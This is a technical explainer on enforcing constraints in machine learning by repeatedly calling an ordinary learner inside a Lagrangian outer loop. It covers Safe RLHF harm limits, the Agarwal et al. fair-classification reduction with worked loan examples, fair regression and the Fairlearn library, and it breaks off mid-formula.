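# Enforcing constraints on AI systems by repeated calls to ordinary learners

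## Constraints, penalties and the idea of a reduction

Constrained training seeks the best machine-learning model among those that keep some measured quantity, such as an error rate or a harm score, at or below a fixed level. Standard training software doesn't accept such a limit. It adjusts the model to minimize a single objective, which is one number computed from the model and the data. One family of methods leaves this training procedure unchanged and runs it repeatedly, with a second, much smaller procedure changing the objective between runs. Researchers developed the approach for fair classification and later applied it to reinforcement learning and the safety training of language models.

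Take a chat assistant that should be as helpful as possible, provided that the harm score of its answers, averaged over a large set of prompts, stays at or below 0.1. Write θ for the model's parameters, f(θ) for average helpfulness with a minus sign in front (so that smaller is better), and g₁(θ) for the average harm score minus 0.1. The limit then reads g₁(θ) ≤ 0. With m limits instead of one, the problem is:

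minimise f(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

A model that meets every limit is feasible, and the figure 0.1 is the constraint level.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on a problem of this form, using one auxiliary model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They first formulated a limit on the harm score of every response, but found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. This allows some harmful answers as long as enough others score well below the limit.

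### Three ways to train under a limit

The most common way to enforce a constraint is with a fixed penalty. The developer picks a coefficient c, adds c·g₁(θ) to the objective and trains as usual. The software doesn't have to change, and each training step takes about as much computation as before.

A specialised constrained optimiser handles the limit directly. Sequential quadratic programming replaces the problem at each step with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Projection methods move the parameters back into the feasible set after each step. When that set has a simple shape, projection keeps every intermediate model feasible, unlike the other approaches. But a limit on average behaviour over a dataset does not produce a simple feasible set. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, note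 that just checking such a constraint can take a pass through all the data, and that its complexity almost rules out projection.

The outer loop keeps the penalised objective but varies the coefficient. It trains a model with an ordinary procedure, measures how far the result is above or below the limit, raises or lowers the coefficient accordingly, and trains again. The ordinary procedure is called the learner, or oracle, and is a black box that minimises whatever single objective it is given. A reduction is a method that solves one learning problem using only a solver for another, with a guarantee that carries over to the original problem.

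### Why a penalty coefficient is not a limit

In the position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025, revised 2026) argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient sets the rate at which training trades the constrained quantity against the objective, but nobody can tell from the coefficient before training what level the quantity will reach.

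They use a small network that classifies handwritten digits to illustrate the work needed to find a suitable coefficient. At most 50 per cent of the network's weights may be active. They search by bisection, using two runs to bracket the target and then repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Training run | Penalty coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
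| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The seventh run was slightly on the wrong side of the limit but within their tolerance of one percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the limit hurts performance. Their figures do not support this here. Training accuracy was between 99.96 and 100 per cent in all seven runs, including the one with a quarter of the weights active, so the experiment is evidence only about how much work the search takes.

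A second experiment does show a loss of accuracy. The task is to separate 400 points into two classes while keeping the average predicted probability of class 0 at or above 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried a grid of 20 fixed penalty coefficients from 0 to 100, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave an average of 54 per cent, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75 per cent with an accuracy of only 74 per cent. They then let the coefficient adjust itself during training, using the same 20 values as step sizes. Fifteen of these hit the target with 84 per cent accuracy, and the coefficient settled at 1.83. They concede that a finer grid might well have found a usable fixed value between 1 and 2.15, but argue that a step size can be off by orders of magnitude and still work, whereas a fixed coefficient has to be nearly right.

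They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. If a developer relaxes a harm limit from 0.1 to 0.2, others can see the change and object to it. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues also construct a problem for which no coefficient works.

Proponents of constraints accept penalties for regularisers, soft preferences, objectives that are traded off against others, and proxy measures without a clear acceptable value. These have no natural threshold, so a hard limit would impose a precise cutoff that the problem does not justify. If the problem is convex, the constrained optimum also minimises a penalised objective with the right coefficients, although the developer still has to find them. Proponents also grant that coefficients adjusted during training can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met on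 training data may be violated on new data, which penalties do not prevent either.

The argument supports stating the constraint level, but it supports a reduction less than it may seem to. Bisection is already an outer loop that calls an ordinary training procedure, measures the constraint and picks the next weight. Ramirez and colleagues recommend instead changing the weight after every gradient step within a single run, which added 5.2 and 1.6 per cent to the running time in their two tests. If a reduction trains a model to completion at every round, the extra runs need another justification. The main advantages of a reduction are a guarantee and the freedom to use any learner. It also handles several constraints at once, where bisection has no single interval to halve.

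### Prices, players and the saddle point

The outer loop works with the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus each constraint function times its own nonnegative weight:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

The weight λᵢ is the multiplier of constraint i, and it sets how much helpfulness must rise to justify a given rise in harm. At λ₁ = 3, an extra 0.01 of average harm is worth accepting only if it brings more than 0.03 of helpfulness. The constraint level does not affect which model the learner picks. In the running example, the level enters the term λ₁(harm − 0.1) only through the constant −0.1·λ₁, which is the same for every model. The level matters only in the outer loop, which compares the measured harm with 0.1.

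One can read the Lagrangian L as the payoff of a game in which a model player chooses θ to make L small and a multiplier player chooses λ to make it large. If the model violates a constraint, the multiplier player gains by raising that constraint's multiplier. If the model meets all constraints with room to spare, the best multipliers are all zero. With no limit on the multipliers, the penalty for any violation would be unlimited, so the game would enforce the constraints exactly. Algorithms need a limit on the sum of the multipliers, called the multiplier bound R. Under this bound, violating the worst constraint by an amount v adds a penalty of at most R·v, so a model that violates constraints can still be the better choice if it lowers f by more than the penalty.

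A saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating. One may not exist if the model player must choose a single model, so the player is allowed to choose a mixture, a randomised model that draws one of several trained models and uses it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the Lagrangian is linear in the mixture's probabilities, so a saddle point exists and the order in which the players move makes no difference. Without mixtures the order can matter, and there can be a duality gap, which is the difference between the optimal value of the constrained problem and the value found by optimising over multipliers.

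The players find an approximate saddle point by playing repeatedly. In each round, one call to the learner produces the model player's best response, which is the model that is optimal for the current multipliers. The multiplier player uses a no-regret method, an update rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved that when one player of a zero-sum game updates this way and the other always best-responds, the averages of their choices approach a solution of the game.

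```
1  start with λ = 0
2  for t = 1, …, T:  θ_t ← Learner( f + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ )
3                    measure g(θ_t);  λ ← Project( λ + η·g(θ_t) )
4  return the mixture that draws each of θ_1, …, θ_T with probability 1/T
```

Here η is the step size, and Project returns the nearest point at which all multipliers are nonnegative and sum to at most R. Suppose η is 5 and the first call returns an assistant with an average harm score of 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 by 0.2. The multiplier then rises from 0 to 1, and the second call trains for helpfulness minus harm. If the second assistant scores 0.06, the multiplier falls to 0.8.

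Line 3 only requires measuring each constraint. The outer loop never differentiates gᵢ, so the constraint can be a count or a proportion, for which gradients are useless. This leaves the difficulty to the learner, which must still minimise an objective that contains the count.

How close the loop comes to a saddle point depends on the learner error ρ and the multiplier player's average regret. The learner error is how far the learner's answer falls short of the best achievable value of the objective it was given. The sum of the learner error and the average regret is an upper bound on the saddle-point gap ε, the most that both players together could gain by changing their choices.

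Cotter and colleagues show that if the gap is at most ε, the mixture's expected objective is at most ε above that of the best feasible model. Its expected violation of any constraint is at most ε/(R − Λ), where Λ is the sum of the average multipliers. The second bound is useful only if R is well above Λ. If at least one available model satisfies every constraint with slack γ, the feasibility margin, then Λ is at most (ε + the range of f)/γ, so R can be set large enough. For example, if f varies by at most 1, the margin is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, then Λ is at most 10.1, and R = 20.2 keeps the expected violation to at most about 0.001. A larger R would tighten the bound at the same gap, but reaching that gap would take more rounds. If no model satisfies the constraints with slack, this argument does not guarantee that any given R is large enough.

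### Where reductions between learning problems come from

The loop comes from two lines of work. One is the work on games just described, which Freund and Schapire used to explain boosting, a way of combining weak learners into an accurate classifier. In each round, the booster reweights the training examples, and a weak learner, only somewhat better than guessing, fits the reweighted data. The other is a programme that John Langford, Alina Beygelzimer and others began in the 2000s. In *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005) took the idea of a reduction from complexity theory, where it is mostly used to prove problems hard, and used it to solve new learning problems with existing algorithms. For example, they showed how to use a learner for yes-or-no questions to handle many classes with different costs for each mistake. If that learner's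 error rate is e, the expected cost is at most 2e times the expected sum of all the costs. Langford's blog, Machine Learning (Theory), lists a similar result for reinforcement learning.

These guarantees promise a good solution if the learner does well on the problems that the reduction creates, but those problems may be harder than the ones people usually give it. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) raises this worry in a review of a decade's work. It also counts it as a drawback when each problem depends on the answers to earlier ones, because such problems are harder to run in parallel and errors can compound. The generic loop has this dependence. The 2005 analysis follows the field's convention of counting each call to the learner as one unit of time, which is reasonable for a decision tree but hides nearly all of the computation when a call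 means training a language model.

### What the learner can be

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. The learner searches a family of classifiers, such as decision trees or neural networks, for the one with the lowest error. Many learners accept a separate weight for each training example. Agarwal and colleagues pass the multipliers to the learner through these weights, so the learner needs no information about the fairness constraint.

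A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the state of its surroundings. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error to collect more reward. A language model is also a policy. In the usual setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that one response.

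A reward model scores responses and is trained on human comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and training fits a score r so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Only differences between scores enter this formula, so adding a constant to every score does not change the fit. The constant does not affect rankings, but it can change whether a limit such as "average cost at most 0" is met, so the limit is meaningful only if the zero point is fixed. Dai and colleagues fix it for their harm score, the cost model, by also training on safe and unsafe labels, so that harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below.

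Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, fits a reward model to human preferences, and then adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, the last step also penalises distance from the reference model, which is the language model before this step. The objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the two language models' probability distributions differ. The weight β is a fixed penalty of the kind criticised above, because it sets a trade-off but doesn't specify the final distance.

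Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for that last step. It samples responses from the current model, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely while keeping each update small. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how PPO compares a response's reward with the reward that a second learned function predicts. A multiplier is easy to add to PPO, since the outer loop can subtract λ times the harm score from the reward.

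Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the sampling. For a given reward r, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Training then reduces to fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same kind of loss as a yes-or-no classifier. Because training uses no reward score, a new multiplier has to act through the preference data or a change to the loss.

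### Notation

Notation varies across papers on constrained training, and the same letter sometimes stands for different quantities. For example, Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, lets the learner's permitted error grow with the size of the weights it receives, whereas Cotter and colleagues keep that error fixed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usage elsewhere |
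|---|---|---|
| f, gᵢ | objective to minimise; constraint function, at most 0 when the limit holds | Cotter and colleagues write g₀ for the objective |
| m, T | number of constraints; number of learner calls | |
| λᵢ | multiplier of constraint i | also "dual variable" |
| R | multiplier bound | B in Agarwal and colleagues |
| ε | saddle-point gap, both players together | Agarwal and colleagues bound each player's gain separately, by ν; in Ramirez and colleagues ε is the constraint level |
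| ρ | learner error | τ times the length of the weight vector in Alabi; in Agarwal and colleagues ρ is the largest possible violation |
| γ | feasibility margin (Slater's condition) | the discount on future rewards in reinforcement learning |
| β | weight of the KL penalty | |

The direction of the inequality also varies. Fairness papers usually require a disparity to be at most some level. Alignment papers often require a safety score s(θ) to be at least some level b, although *Safe RLHF* puts an upper limit on a cost. Setting g(θ) = b − s(θ) turns the lower limit into an upper limit, g(θ) ≤ 0. In the same way, the 70 per cent requirement above becomes a requirement that 0.7 minus the average probability be at most 0. When a paper maximises helpfulness under a lower limit on safety, the multiplier therefore appears with a plus sign, as in helpfulness + λ(s(θ) − b), and λ still rises whenever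 the safety score is below b.

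## Fair classification as a sequence of weighted classification problems

The 2018 reduction of Agarwal and colleagues applies to yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Each training example consists of the applicant's features X, a protected attribute A such as race or sex, and a label Y, which is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 otherwise. In the examples below, the bank approves a loan whenever the classifier h predicts 1. The objective is to minimize the error rate, and the constraints limit how differently the classifier may treat the groups defined by A.

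Some earlier methods each built one definition of fairness into one type of model. Others left the learner unchanged and altered the training data or the predictions. Altering the data often leaves substantial unfairness. Altering the predictions requires the protected attribute whenever the classifier is used, and a lender, for example, may not have it. The reduction also leaves the learner unchanged, but it needs the attribute only during training.

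### Fairness definitions as limits on averages

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. Write μₐ(h) for the share of group a that the classifier approves and μ(h) for the share of all applicants. Parity means μₐ(h) = μ(h) for every group, which is equivalent to a pair of inequalities. Each can have some tolerance c:

μₐ(h) − μ(h) ≤ c and μ(h) − μₐ(h) ≤ c

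Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants belong to group a and 200 to group b, and a classifier approves 480 applicants from group a (60 per cent) and 60 from group b (30 per cent). The overall approval rate is 54 per cent, so group a is 6 points above it and group b is 24 points below. At c = 0.05 both groups break a limit, group b by much more. With these group sizes, group b always deviates four times as far as group a, because the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size.

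Agarwal and colleagues describe parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. That rule is also linear in the approval rates, since it can be written as 0.8·μₐ(h) − μ_b(h) ≤ 0 and the same inequality with the groups swapped.

Parity has two well-known flaws. A classifier can satisfy it by judging one group accurately and approving members of the other at random at the same rate. And if repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect classifier violates it. Equalized odds avoids both problems by comparing only people with the same true label. Among applicants who repay, every group must have the same approval rate, and likewise among applicants who default. With two groups, this gives eight inequalities, compared with four for parity.

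Both definitions are special cases of the constraint Mμ(h) ≤ c, where μ(h) is a list of conditional averages, M is a fixed matrix that combines them, and c lists the constraint levels. Each average covers the people who meet some condition, such as belonging to group b and having repaid, and that condition must not depend on the classifier. Equal overall accuracy also fits this form, as does equality of opportunity, which applies the equalized-odds requirement only to people with label 1.

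Calibration and the related notion of predictive parity don't fit this framework. In lending, for example, predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Who is approved depends on the classifier, so this share is a ratio whose denominator changes from one classifier to the next, and it isn't linear in the mixture. Suppose one classifier approves 10 people, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Their repayment rates are 90 and 50 per cent, which average 70 per cent. But an equal mixture of the two approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay, a rate of 54 per cent. Without linearity, the saddle-point argument for mixtures fails.

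A developer can combine several fairness definitions by adding rows to M. If the definitions contradict each other, no classifier meets them all, and the guarantees become vacuous.

### From multipliers to labels and weights

Under demographic parity each group has two multipliers, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Only their difference affects the learner. Call this difference the net multiplier λₐ, which may be negative. For a single classifier the Lagrangian is then

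L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σₐ λₐ(μₐ(h) − μ(h)) + a constant

To turn this into costs for individual people, note that μₐ averages over group a alone. If pₐ is the group's share of the data, each approval in group a adds 1/pₐ times as much to μₐ as it adds to μ. Collecting all the terms that involve one person, with group a and label Y, gives two costs:

cost of predicting 0 = 1 if Y = 1, otherwise 0

cost of predicting 1 = (1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0) + δₐ, where δₐ = λₐ/pₐ − (sum of all net multipliers)

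The Lagrangian is the average of these costs over the data, plus a constant. A limit on group statistics thus becomes a positive or negative amount δₐ added to the cost of each positive prediction, with the same amount for everyone in a group.

Many learners accept only labels and weights, so the reduction then converts each example's two costs into a label and a weight. The new label is the prediction with the lower cost, or 1 if the costs are equal, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. A learner that minimises weighted errors on the new labels also minimises the total cost.

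In the loan example, let the net multipliers be 2 for group a and 0 for group b. The shift is 2/0.8 − 2 = +0.5 for group a and 0/0.2 − 2 = −2 for group b.

| Group | True label | Cost of predicting 0 | Cost of predicting 1 | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1 | **1** | 1 |

Group a keeps its labels, but its defaulters now count three times as much as its repayers. In group b, the conversion relabels every defaulter as positive. This happens whenever the discount on a positive prediction exceeds 1, the cost of an ordinary mistake. A surcharge above 1 would likewise relabel repayers as negative.

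If the learner has access to each applicant's group and correctly estimates their probability of repaying, then without constraints it should approve anyone whose probability exceeds 1/2. A shift of δ moves this cut-off to (1 + δ)/2. In the example, the cut-off becomes 0.75 for group a and −0.5 for group b, so the classifier approves everyone in group b. This reverses the disparity, and the outer loop has to move the multipliers back. A single classifier from the sequence can therefore be far from fair even when the mixture of all of them meets the limits.

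Equalized odds works the same way, except that the shift depends on the label as well as the group:

δ = λ(a, Y)/p(a, Y) − (sum over groups of λ(·, Y))/p(Y)

Here p(a, Y) is the share of the data with group a and label Y, and p(Y) is the share with label Y. The method can thus subtract from the penalty for approving group b's repayers while adding to the penalty for approving its defaulters.

### The outer loop

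The generic loop in the previous section added a step to each multiplier and projected the result back into the allowed range. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the exponentiated-gradient method, which multiplies the weights. It keeps a running score sₖ for each of the m constraints:

```
1  s = 0
2  for t = 1, 2, …:
3      λ_k = R · exp(s_k) / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_m))
4      h_t = Learner(labels and weights computed from λ)
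5      Q = equal mixture of h_1, …, h_t;   λ_avg = average of all λ so far
6      if neither player can gain more than ν against (Q, λ_avg): return Q
7      s_k = s_k + η · (constraint k's value for h_t, minus its level)
```

Line 3 keeps the multipliers positive and their sum below the multiplier bound R, so no projection is needed. The extra 1 in the denominator accounts for the unused part of R, so all the multipliers can shrink together when every constraint holds.

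With R = 10 and the four parity constraints, every multiplier starts at 10/5 = 2. The two multipliers for each group cancel, so the first call trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose it is the one above, with approval rates of 60 and 30 per cent. Let c be 0.05 and the step size η be 0.2. The multiplier for group b's rate being too low rises to 2.09 and the one for its rate being too high falls to 1.90, while those for group a barely move. The shifts are then about +0.20 for group a and −0.81 for group b. For the idealised learner, the cut-offs in the second round would be about 0.60 and 0.09.

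The stopping test needs both players' best responses. The multiplier player's is easy to compute. It sets every multiplier to zero if the mixture meets every constraint, and otherwise puts all of R on the most violated constraint. Computing the model player's best response to the average multipliers takes another learner call. Some single classifier always achieves the minimum, so this response never has to be a mixture. Each round therefore uses two calls, one to produce the next classifier and one to check whether to stop.

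### Guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove three theorems, all assuming that the learner returns an exact minimiser. When their loop stops, neither player can gain more than ν by changing strategy alone, so the saddle-point gap ε is at most 2ν.

**Number of rounds.** Let V be the largest amount by which any single classifier can violate a constraint. With a suitable step size, the loop stops after at most

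4V²R² · ln(m + 1) / ν²

rounds. For demographic parity and equalized odds, V is at most 2. Halving the gap or doubling R quadruples the bound, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints.

The proof uses the fact that each classifier is a best response to its round's multipliers, so no fixed mixture would have had a lower average Lagrangian over the run. It also uses the low regret of the exponentiated-gradient method, which means that no fixed set of multipliers would have done much better against the same classifiers. Because the Lagrangian is linear in both the mixture and the multipliers, both results carry over to the averaged classifiers and multipliers. Neither player can then gain more than the average regret by changing strategy, and this regret is at most R·ln(m + 1)/(ηT) + ηV²R after T rounds.

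**Error and violation.** The second theorem covers new data from the same population. The mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture, plus a statistical term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. It exceeds each constraint level by at most

(1 + 2ν)/R + a statistical term

The first part follows from comparing the returned mixture with any feasible one. In the worst case, the returned mixture incurs a penalty of R·v for a violation v. Its error rate can be at most 1 lower than the feasible mixture's, and the two players' slack adds 2ν, so R·v is at most 1 + 2ν.

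This bound requires a feasible mixture but no feasibility margin. It is looser than the bound of Cotter and colleagues in the previous section, and it doesn't fall below 1/R however small the gap is. In the earlier example, with R = 20.2 and a gap of 0.01, their bound on the violation was about 0.001, while this one is about 0.05. To guarantee violations below 0.01 with this bound, a developer has to set R above 100.

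The statistical term depends on the number of training examples in the group. For most model families, it shrinks with the square root of that number, so the term is ten times as large for a group with 200 examples as for one with 20,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, whom the constraint may be meant to protect. In the theory, the constraints are also slightly looser during training, because sampling error could otherwise make the best fair classifier violate them on the training sample.

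Running the loop until its optimisation error is far below the statistical error makes little sense. The third theorem sets the gap and R so that, as the number of examples n grows, both errors shrink at the same rate. With these settings, the worst-case number of rounds grows as n² in the usual square-root case.

An exact minimiser is a strong assumption, because logistic regression, for example, minimises a smooth substitute for the weighted error rate.

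### Experiments on four data sets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with two ordinary learners, logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, both from the scikit-learn library. They split each data set at random into 75 per cent for training and 25 per cent for testing.

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | earns more than $50,000 a year | gender; also gender and race together |
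| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffends | race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | passes the bar exam | race (black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | has a prestigious occupation | gender |

The experiments compared the reduction with an unconstrained classifier and three other methods. Post-processing adjusts a trained classifier's scores to remove the disparity, and it works for both fairness definitions. The other two methods, reweighting and relabelling, apply only to demographic parity. Reweighting changes the weights of examples so that group and label become statistically independent. Relabelling trains a classifier, flips the labels of examples near its decision boundary until the disparity in the labels disappears, and trains again. The reduction also changes weights and labels, but it chooses new ones each round based on the last classifier's disparity.

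Agarwal and colleagues ran the reduction with tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1 to trace the trade-off between error and disparity. They measured error on the test data, and disparity as the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate, computed separately for each true label under equalized odds.

The reduction generally matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs between the two but often left substantial disparity. Post-processing made disparity statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error rate than the reduction had at the same level of disparity.

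Almost all the methods reduced disparity considerably with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, which had the largest relative increase in error. On the other data sets, even the simpler baselines improved fairness with little loss of accuracy, so those comparisons reflect the data more than the reduction.

The main experiments also don't show how well the reduction works when the deployed classifier has no access to the protected attribute, although Agarwal and colleagues present not needing it as one of the reduction's advantages. Post-processing needs the attribute at test time, so they included it among the features for every method to make the comparison fair.

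### Grid search for a few constraints

With few constraints, a developer can use grid search instead of solving the game. The developer trains one classifier for each of a fixed set of multipliers and keeps the one with the preferred trade-off. The result is a single deterministic classifier, though it may be somewhat less accurate or violate the constraints slightly.

A one-dimensional grid is enough for demographic parity with two groups. The shifts always average to zero over the data, so pₐδₐ + p_bδ_b = 0, and choosing one shift determines the other. In the worked example, 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.2 × (−2) sum to zero. Different multipliers can therefore produce the same training problem. Net multipliers of 0 and −0.5 give the same shifts as 2 and 0, but use a quarter as much of R.

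The grid has two dimensions for three groups under parity or two groups under equalized odds. In the version of the adult data with four groups, it would have three dimensions under parity and six under equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues considered computationally prohibitive. In their experiments with two groups, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but came very close to the full method on the test data.

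Grid search is also preferable for large models, because using the mixture requires storing every classifier it may draw. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose grid search for this reason in *FIFA*, where they trained ResNet-18, an image network, to predict whether a celebrity in a photo has blond hair, with equalized odds between men and women. At a tolerance of 0.01 and with the standard loss, the fairness violation was 6.7 per cent on the training data and 20.3 per cent on the test data. With the exponentiated-gradient method and logistic regression on the adult income data, both figures were about 6.8 per cent.

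These experiments use different models and data, but the pattern fits the statistical term in the theorem, which grows for flexible model families and small groups. Deng and colleagues changed the loss so that training keeps the decision boundary further from examples in rare groups, and the test violation in the photo task fell to 2.8 per cent. The outer loop stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the learner.

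### More than two classes, and numerical scores

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the method to classifiers with more than two labels. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same probability of receiving each label, so nobody has to choose one label as the favourable outcome. They also enforce several fairness definitions at once. The 2018 formulation allowed this in principle, but Agarwal and colleagues left open how to trade off accuracy against several definitions. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their method with six others on seven multi-class and three binary data sets, and report fairness improvements of up to 92 per cent.

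Many institutions use a score instead of a yes-or-no prediction and leave the decision to an employee. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) adapts the reduction to scores between 0 and 1 under two definitions of fairness.

The first is statistical parity, which for scores requires the whole distribution to be the same in every group. For every threshold z, the share of each group that scores at least z must be close to the overall share. Any yes-or-no rule based on a cut-off then satisfies parity too. Because this gives infinitely many constraints, the method uses a grid of N evenly spaced thresholds. For most common loss functions, this changes the loss by at most 1/N.

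A score now amounts to N yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold, and the loss splits into N parts in the same way. If the true value is 0.3, raising the score past 0.2 reduces the loss and raising it past 0.4 increases it. A "yes" at each threshold therefore changes the loss by its own amount, and the multipliers shift that amount as before. With two groups and 40 thresholds there are 160 constraints instead of 4, but the worst-case number of rounds only about triples, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

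The exact conversion makes each learner call large because it creates a separate example for each person and threshold. With 40 thresholds, 1,000 people become 40,000 examples. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu also propose a heuristic that keeps the data at its original size. For each person, they find the score with the lowest combined cost under the current multipliers, then fit these target scores by ordinary least squares. This ignores how much the combined cost rises when a prediction misses its target, so the guarantee for an exact learner no longer applies. A similar shortcut uses the task's own loss, such as logistic loss.

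The other definition, bounded group loss, requires the average loss in every group to stay below a set level. This is easier to enforce because the objective and the constraints use the same loss. An example from group a keeps its label and gets the weight 1 + λₐ/pₐ. If the group's share pₐ is 0.2 and its multiplier λₐ is 0.5, each example counts 3.5 times. The limits may be too strict for any model to meet, so the algorithm checks its result and reports failure if the violation is too large. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu suggest treating failure as a sign that the affected group needs more data or more informative features. Requiring equal losses would mean lowering accuracy for everyone else, which doesn't help that group.

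Their experiments covered only statistical parity. They used the adult income data, the law school data with grades as the target, and crime rates in 1,994 US communities, plus random samples of 2,000 examples from each of the two larger sets. They trained on half of each set. They ran the exact conversion only on the crime data and the two samples because it required too much computation for the larger sets. The methods reduced disparity substantially with little increase in loss, except on the crime data, where loss rose more for the same reduction in disparity. The methods also matched or beat an earlier linear method that removes only the correlation between score and group.

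On the full adult data, however, the 2018 classification method did slightly better, even though it enforces parity at only one cut-off. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu attribute this to their shortcuts. The shortcuts and the exact conversion gave mostly similar results on the small data sets where they could compare the two.

### The Fairlearn library

Fairlearn is an open-source Python library that implements the exponentiated-gradient method and grid search. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists six fairness definitions for these two methods: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal error rates and bounded group loss. The library also contains methods that alter the data or the predictions, and one that trains a neural network against an adversary. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, and the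 library has no automated tool for choosing among the methods.

According to Fairlearn's class documentation, the reduction works with any model that has a prediction function and a training function that accepts features, labels and example weights. A developer can therefore wrap an existing scikit-learn model without changing it. For classification, the labels must be 0 or 1.

Unlike the 2018 algorithm, the implementation solves a small linear programme after each round to find the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far, instead of always weighting them equally. It also stops after 50 rounds by default, even if the gap is still above the target. Its stated guarantee depends on the gap it reached. The error rate is within twice that gap of the best achievable, and the violation is at most twice the sum of the gap and the parameter eps. At the default eps of 0.01, the guarantee allows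 a violation of up to 0.02 even when the gap is zero.

The parameter name eps can mislead developers. The documentation still describes eps as the allowed violation, but since version 0.5.0 it has only set the multiplier bound. Developers set the constraint level in the constraint object they pass in, for example as an upper bound on each group's loss.

The trained object stores every classifier with its probability and draws one at random for each person. Two applicants with identical features can therefore get different decisions, and so can the same applicant on a second try, unless the developer fixes the random seed. Fairlearn's developers warn that a mathematical guarantee about a disparity measure does not make the results fair.

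## How many calls to the learner are needed

A reduction is useful only if its learner calls finish in a reasonable time. The usual standard is oracle-efficiency. An oracle-efficient algorithm provably solves its problem, and its number of learner calls and its running time (counting each call as one step) both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

A single call to the learner, counted here as one step, may require solving an intractable problem. For example, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrary data is computationally hard in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore that the constrained problem can be solved quickly if the learner is fast on the problems that the outer loop creates. *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) uses the example of facility location, where a firm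 picks sites for a fixed number of facilities to minimise its customers' average distance to the nearest one. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, but a solver may still be fast on a particular road map. The paper's reduction keeps the map and changes only the customers' weights, so it can use a solver that is fast on that map.

### The worst-case bound and actual run times

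For demographic parity with k groups, the bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved on the number of rounds becomes

16R² · ln(2k + 1) / ν²

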